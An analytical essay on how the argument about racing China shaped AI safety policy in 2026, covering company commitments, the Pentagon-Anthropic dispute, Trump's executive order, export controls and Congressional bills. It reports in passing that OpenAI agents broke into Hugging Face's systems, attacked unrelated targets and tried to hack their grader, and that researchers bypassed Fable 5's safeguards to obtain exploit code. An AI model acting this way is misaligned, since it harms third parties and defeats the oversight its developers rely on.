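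The argument for these exceptions is that a careful company that stops may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Anthropic warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. If the leading company stops just before its models acquire a dangerous ability, and the next company is two months behind, the world gets the ability two months later, or somewhat later if the second company had been copying the first. The company that stopped also loses customers and probably staff.

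This is a good argument against an indefinite pause by one company. It is weaker against a short pause, or against safeguards a company can add while it keeps working. A company that pauses also avoids the risk that its own model escapes or is stolen, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic's experience shows that one company's commitments can influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic thinks these policies helped shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 at what it later called a reasonable cost. But those safeguards did not require it to stop training, so they are only weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

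The main objection to the exceptions is that each company can cite the others' exceptions to justify its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise only partly answers this, because many small increases can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one careless company creates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the other eleven companies with safety policies each add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards, each can call its own contribution small, but the total risk more than doubles, to 2.1%.

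Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it never promised to pause under all circumstances, since the older policy already had an exception based on competitors' actions and the company could always revise it. But the exception has grown since 2023, when it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025 it applied if any developer created a serious risk by passing a threshold without proper safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise, although by its own account the situation it feared had not yet happened.

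This version of the race argument also supports regulation. If a company cannot be careful alone without falling behind, a law that binds all its American competitors removes much of the problem. Anthropic agrees, writing that the best approach is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety of every relevant frontier developer. Such a law would not bind developers that operate only in China, but they have been months behind the leading American companies, which are much closer to one another.

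### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for its competitors. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

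OpenAI also began to monitor its most capable models during training, which required about 20% more compute. If all its computing required that much more, and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, OpenAI would be set back by about five weeks. That is far longer than the delay of a week or less that Astral Codex Ten estimated for state safety laws. A five-week delay is still small compared with a 7-month lead over China, but it could determine which American company releases the best model first.

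On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not cite a competitor as an excuse. This is a limited counterexample to the idea that no company will slow down alone, because the pause was partial and followed a serious failure in OpenAI's own security. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and by then it wanted the whole industry to slow down. It is rewriting its framework, so the exception for competitors may change.

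### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic kept two other limits in 2026, although it lost a major customer over them. It would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It accepted many other military uses, and the Defense Department reportedly used Claude during the American intervention in Venezuela. A company can keep limits like these whatever its rivals do, and without slowing its research.

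The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the department ended a contract worth an estimated $200 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also set out to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so that military contractors would have to stop working with it.

Officials argued mainly that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms. He also said the military had to be prepared for what China was doing, but China was a secondary theme. Hegseth had come closer to a race argument in his January AI strategy, where he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that as far as he knew, the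 two limits had not held back the military's use of Claude.

The race argument supports the department's demand for fewer limits on Claude better than it supports the decision to punish Anthropic by labelling it a risk. An official who feared falling behind China might reasonably want fewer limits, but the label cut the military off from one of the leading American developers.

Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked most of the designation. The department's records showed that it had acted because of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", and Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." In August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

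An appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend a separate designation under a federal procurement law. The court reasoned that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war, since the United States was by then fighting Iran. The order was not a final ruling. Despite Anthropic's victory in California, the department said in September that it had stopped using the company's products.

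OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the department soon after Anthropic refused. OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, though it said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Google and xAI were already supplying the military with AI. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of two uses it considered dangerous, but the department could still get AI from at least three other suppliers.

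## Government review of models before release, May and June 2026

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off an executive order on testing advanced AI models about three hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Few decision-makers have so openly given the race argument as their reason for stopping a particular constraint. Trump signed almost the same order on June 2.

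The order was a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. While the Defense Department was trying to stop using Anthropic's products, other officials worried about how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had shared the model only with the government and a small group of companies, so they could repair their systems first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from adding more companies to the group. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely.

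Officials disagreed about what should replace these improvised decisions. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models much as the government approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers."

### What the draft order said

Most of the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, told federal agencies to improve their own defences against hackers. One section concerned AI developers. It gave agencies 60 days to:

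- create a classified test of hacking ability, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models were "covered frontier models"
- design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- arrange for officials and developers to choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and hospitals could strengthen their systems early

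The section stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also left open what would happen if the tests showed a model was dangerous, as Mitchell (2026) had reported the day before in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*.

The draft's 90-day period ended when the trusted partners received the model, though many news reports wrongly described it as the wait before public release. The draft set no limit on how much longer the public might wait.

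OpenAI and Anthropic began letting the government test their models in 2024, and Google and Microsoft agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner (*Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). A former official told CyberScoop that earlier tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models by themselves (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

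### How the signing fell apart

On May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Officials had already briefed David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review period, according to a Washington Post story syndicated as *Silicon override* (2026).

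*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, Politico, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Sacks did next, based on unnamed sources that include a senior White House official. The official said Sacks began raising objections on Wednesday night, then called Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it." Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that federal reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

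Sacks did not answer Politico's request for comment, but he had made part of this case in public. On his podcast earlier in May, he said pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public (quoted in Pigman 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

Accounts conflict about the part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg played. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that both men and Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor, also citing unnamed people, said the three had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk replied, "This is false. I still don't know what was in that executive order", and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg.

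The Post's story partly supports these denials. It says calls from all three men helped persuade Trump, but it places Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced the postponement. Those two calls may have helped keep the order from being revived that day, but the evidence that they stopped the signing is weak. The accounts agree much more about Sacks's role.

| Explanation for the postponement | Who gave it | Named source? |
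|---|---|---|
| The order could get in the way of America's lead over China | Trump, speaking to reporters | Yes |
| Sacks warned that reviews would slow companies and help China | Officials, to Politico and the Post | No |
| Sacks warned that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory | Officials, to Politico and the Post | No |
| Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony | Four people, to Politico | No |
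| Trump "just hates regulation" | One person, to Axios | No |

Trump said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," according to the Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). He was right about that. CAISI, the federal testing body, had just estimated the US lead over DeepSeek's best model at about eight months. But a large lead also makes a delay easier to accept, and Trump did not say how much of the lead he thought the US would lose because of the order.

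The companies most affected did not all share his concern. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support for the order. They already gave the government early access to their models, so the scheme may have been less of a burden for them than for Meta or Musk's xAI.

### The case against the order, and the replies

Sacks and other opponents of the draft feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, which was a better argument than a general warning about China. If most large developers took part, a company that refused could look reckless to its customers, and a later president could make the existing scheme a legal requirement. White House officials replied that the order would not bind future administrations. That is true, but it means a future administration could also abandon the draft's promise not to create a licence.

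Another drawback was delay, because a company that submitted a model for 90 days of review would release it later than a competitor that did not. Sacks also said that small updates could get held up, but officials disputed this.

The government might not have had enough people to do the testing, either. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each one spent 90 days in review, testers would have about six to examine at any time. Defense One (2026) reported that the Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme that the order was meant to expand, had hired just ten people by late May.

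Two law professors, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), accept in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that these drawbacks are real, and add that officials could favour some companies when helping to choose the trusted partners. But they think the danger of cyberattacks justifies accepting the drawbacks, and they call the draft about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be.

Their best reply is that without an order, the government would still want access to powerful models and would get it through private arrangements with no fixed rules. They quote Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They expect that after a serious attack, a White House under pressure would improvise something much harsher. Frazier was not neutral, since he and Ball had earlier proposed a similar testing period. The two professors leave the question of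 staffing open.

### Pressure from Trump's own supporters

Many of Trump's allies wanted a stricter order. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump, asking him to require government testing and approval of powerful models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter.

The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. As reported, the second question assumes that the threat exists, which probably explains the higher figure, and neither question mentions delay or competition with China. The poll therefore does not show how many Republicans would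 accept Trump's reason for stopping the order, but it suggests that the draft, which gave the government no power to block models, was weaker than most of them wanted.

### The order Trump signed

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off a decision forever. Trump approved a new version on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

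The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cuts the government's period of access from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable change, which gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations. The NSA still decides which models are covered, and the scheme is still voluntary.

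Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary. However, the May draft was already voluntary and contained the same sentence ruling out a licence, so if Sacks won those concessions, he did so before he called Trump. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war".

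If the United States has an eight-month lead, as CAISI estimates, a full 90-day review would reduce it to about five months at release, and a 30-day review would reduce it to about seven. The actual loss could be larger because the trusted partners have the model before the public does, or smaller because a company can run its own tests during the government's review. In either case, the company's researchers can keep working on the next model.

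Companies were already accepting delays of this length. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use, on June 9, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Sacks could say that this made an order unnecessary, but it also makes it hard to argue that a 30-day wait would end America's lead.

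The race argument therefore delayed the order by twelve days and removed up to 60 days from each review. The shorter reviews addressed the complaint about speed but did not reduce the fear of a future licence. The order could also lead to talks with China on a similar framework, since WIRED reports that Bessent had been waiting for a domestic policy before exploring them. A joint framework would weaken the argument that America should not restrain itself because China will not.

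### Amodei's call for compulsory testing

Anthropic's chief executive wanted the government to go further. In early June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* welcomed Trump's order as an incremental step and proposed that the law treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

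Amodei said Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed the real ones. He believed that Mythos had shown what form the risks would take for cyberattacks, and that biological risks might soon follow.

Unlike the voluntary scheme, a compulsory test would not put careful American companies behind careless ones. It could also benefit Anthropic, which had more money for testing than smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

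### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government blocked two of Anthropic's models within days, without the legal process that Amodei had proposed. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity users. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

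Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the discovery was minor. It warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

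Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. If the results are correct, the ban denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

The Commerce Department treated online access to a model as an export for the first time, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of its two legal grounds for the ban was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. Three weeks earlier, in May, fear of China had been a reason to stop a voluntary review.

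The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic promised to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and the department kept the right to restore the ban. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

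### Whether the voluntary scheme became a licence

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". It also quotes Ball, who thought the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

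Sacks could see this as proof that his fear was justified. OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best model, and OpenAI linked its limited release to the process that Trump's order had started.

But cancelling the order would probably not have prevented any of this. The White House had restricted access to Mythos before there was an order, and the ban on Fable 5 relied on export law. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised rules fits these events better. The agencies had until August to design the voluntary scheme, so in June neither company had a published standard to meet or a settled way to appeal.

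The delays were short. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled its general release for July 9 (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). That was 13 days after the limited launch, less than half the period Sacks had negotiated.

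## The call for a slowdown and its reception, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had described the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable." If every company in the democratic countries slowed down, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that he thought China was the country most likely to overtake the United States.

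The change was smaller than those quotations suggest, because Amodei had already allowed for a modest slowdown in his January essay. He wanted to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years and let democratic ones use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for using a lead this way. By September, Amodei thought a slowdown had become urgent.

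### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not ask them to stop training.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The break-in had led OpenAI to pause some of its training in August. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars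 in damage. That period ends in September 2027, so it is too early to check the forecast.

In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of AI companies had already said that safety might require slower development. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

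Amodei had changed his mind about the danger and about how useful extra time would be. His objection in January was that authoritarian countries would keep going, and neither of his two reasons concerns China or suggests that such countries had become more willing to stop. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Witnesses had made a similar point to the Senate that year, doubting that anyone knew what to do with a pause. Amodei now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

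His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
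- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

### What he proposed for China

Amodei wrote that the size of America's lead over "authoritarian regimes" would determine how much its companies could slow down. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He thought Chinese projects would run the safety risks American companies were trying to avoid. Even if they escaped those risks, he thought, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily.

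He therefore wanted strict verification of any agreement with Beijing. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. The plan also included a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. Anthropic would benefit from all these measures because Chinese developers compete with it.

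In January, Amodei had used the race argument to rule out a substantial slowdown. In September he still used it, but to limit how large the slowdown could be. He told CBS the next day that he did not know whether a worldwide speed limit was possible, but that countries should try.

### The replies in the United States

President Trump rejected the idea on September 13, during a trip to Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He was right about the lead, but Amodei had proposed to slow down only as far as that lead allowed, and Trump did not explain why this would be too far. A better reply would be that nobody can measure the lead precisely enough to know how far the United States could safely slow down. Estimates for 2026 range from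 six to nine months, and a government that relied on an estimate that was too high could lose more of its lead than it intended.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), a commentary on the website UnHerd, took Trump's side. Its title is hard to reconcile with a plan to cut off China's supply of chips, and Chinese state media did not treat the plan as a gift.

Trump also denied that the danger existed. On September 14 he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax." Huang has also dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. Like Marc Andreessen's argument in 2023, this position implies that a slowdown would have no benefit and so could not justify losing any of the lead. The summer's break-ins make it hard to deny that AI agents can get out of control, though the damage was small and does not prove that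 a catastrophe is near.

David Sacks criticised Amodei's proposal without mentioning China, at least in the posts that Garekar quotes. He said it smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to hold back newer rivals. Sacks wrote that if Anthropic found its unreleased models frightening, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that AI companies had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous legal claims after a damaging cyberattack.

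This advice is hard to reconcile with Sacks's reported warning to Trump in May that federal reviews of new models would hurt the United States in its race with China. A slowdown by the leading American companies would reduce the US lead by the same amount whether they chose it or the government ordered it. Sacks seems to object more to government power than to the delay.

Sacks's suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. It might therefore gain from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. Karpf thinks the industry should not regulate itself. Trump made the opposite complaint to Sacks's, that strict regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy," and the two complaints can hardly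 both be true of the same rules.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described their agreement as unusual. Some campaigners wanted more than the companies were offering. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. The letter mentioned national security but not China.

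The most direct criticism of Amodei's reasoning about the race came from a newsletter on education. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he questions what China would be leading in, since a better model is not enough to produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government well enough to win a war. Amodei can answer that both outcomes are possible and both are bad. Bauschard also argues that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to attack while it still could, an objection that is harder to dismiss.

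### Whether America can slow down and stay ahead

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but the American lead was six to nine months. These figures are compatible only if the lead grows, China also slows down, or American companies have recently sped up so much that they can slow down without China catching up.

The last possibility has some support, since METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year. Suppose that all the leading American developers have doubled their pace and now go back to the old one. An ability that would have arrived in one year arrives in two, which gives researchers an extra year. What happens to a 7-month lead, counted in months of progress at the old pace, then depends on China:

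| Chinese developers' pace before the American slowdown | Share of their progress that is copied | The 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a year ago | None | Stays at 7 months |
| Also doubled | Half | Gone after 14 months |
| Also doubled | None | Gone after 7 months |

If half of China's progress comes from following American work, as in the middle row, that half slows down when the Americans do, even without an agreement, and the lead lasts twice as long.

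Chinese companies follow American ones, as DeepSeek's quick adoption of reasoning models showed. Comparing computing power gives a very rough idea of how much they copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. With that advantage, the American lead should have grown steadily, but it has gone up and down since 2023. If copying made up the whole difference, it would account for 0.9 of every 1.9 units of Chinese progress, or 47%. The 47% figure is an upper guess, because American companies may not be that much faster and their compute advantage has changed over time.

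An American slowdown would probably take time to slow Chinese developers, since they kept advancing in 2023 while the best released American model barely improved. A company eight months behind can still learn from eight months of American work, so it can keep catching up for some time after the leader slows down. Copying helps Chinese companies catch up more than it helps them pull ahead.

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. He argues that its main advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. His estimate implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. By that rule, an American laboratory that halved its research compute would lose about 30% of its speed but still be a third faster than its Chinese counterpart.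 It could use the freed compute to improve safety and security, or to run AI for customers and the military.

He also thinks a slowdown might delay progress less than it seems, because haste causes delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved. But these setbacks come from one company, and other developers might have avoided them without slowing down.

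The argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in compute. Parrack discusses two dangers that would weaken it. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. Security matters as much. Parrack writes that China could take most of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, so part of the time gained should go into protecting them.

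### The reaction in China

Chinese state media attacked the essay within two days. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper's longer article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), said the American companies wanted to preserve their market dominance and pointed out that they were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. Sacks had made nearly the same accusation in Washington.

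The Shanghai news site Guancha complained in a headline that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow AI down (观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026)). The complaint had some basis, since Amodei cited China as a reason to limit the slowdown and Trump cited it as a reason not to slow down at all.

The official anger was mostly about how Amodei described China. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) notes that the calls for a slowdown in June and July got some coverage in Chinese media but no official response. The government reacted only when Amodei combined the idea with criticism of the Communist Party and a request for tighter chip controls. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also far more prominent, but it suggests that Beijing was not rejecting the slowdown itself.

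Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism much like that in the United States. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing worry about the most advanced models and interest in slowing down as one response. The two researchers stress that the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea.

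Amodei's conditions could make an agreement harder to reach. China has little reason to accept a deal that protects America's lead, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development and offer restraint by both sides as the alternative. Washington would then bargain with the chip controls, whereas Amodei wants to keep them while the two governments talk. The threat could backfire by convincing Beijing that the safety talks were a trap, as Chinese newspapers were already saying.

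### What the White House did next

Trump had refused to slow down, but over the next three months his administration took several steps that supporters of a slowdown wanted.

Xi Jinping came to the United States on a state visit later in September. Fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline does not limit what either country can build, so neither loses ground in the race by having one. It could still help prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis.

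In early October the White House published the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommended industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. According to the Washington Examiner, on October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

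In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. He had cited the race in September as a reason to refuse, but now he made it a condition for accepting guardrails. He did not say how far behind would be too far, so he could use the condition to justify almost any decision. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

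About two weeks later the task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, but the administration had shown in June that it could use export controls to shut down a company's best models, so a developer might hesitate to ignore the deadline. Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach in effect requires approval before release. Sacks had warned Trump in May that a voluntary scheme could become such a requirement.

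None of these federal measures limited how fast companies could develop AI. The race argument seems to have been effective against an official slowdown but much less so against outside scrutiny. One reason may be that auditors can work while training continues, so audits are likely to cause only a short delay.

### Polls on safety and staying ahead

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The question did not mention China or what respondents would have to give up to slow AI down. Gallup's 2025 survey included a trade-off but also did not mention China.

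The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for a more cautious approach, polled American voters about the AI race in June 2024. Time reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and strict testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China. In a separate question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to moving as fast as possible to be first.

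These results show that mentioning a race does not automatically turn voters against safety rules. But the questions made caution seem to have few downsides. The cautious option in the first question included holding other countries back, and the one in the second included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Neither question asked whether people would accept safety rules if China took the lead as a result, which is the choice Trump says they face. The poll was also taken before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the break-ins of 2026, which could have moved opinion in opposite directions.

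### The bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had published three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, they share a basic design in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The companies and the White House had spent much of 2025 trying to override stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would do so.

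The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other House members from both parties introduced on July 23, seven weeks after Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft law, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it. Supporters of a safety law were now using the language of the race in its favour. The Alliance for a Better Future, for example, praised the July version for protecting Americans "while preserving America's leadership in AI", in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

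Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the first week of December. It would go further than Biden's reporting rules or California's SB 1047 by requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The race argument therefore applies more strongly to it than to the other two, because a slow regulator could delay every American release but not a Chinese model offered only in China.

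Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and followed it with a discussion draft.

In October Politico published a draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Critics of Amodei's motives could fairly cite the draft, because a company's lobbying is usually better evidence of what it wants than its essays are.

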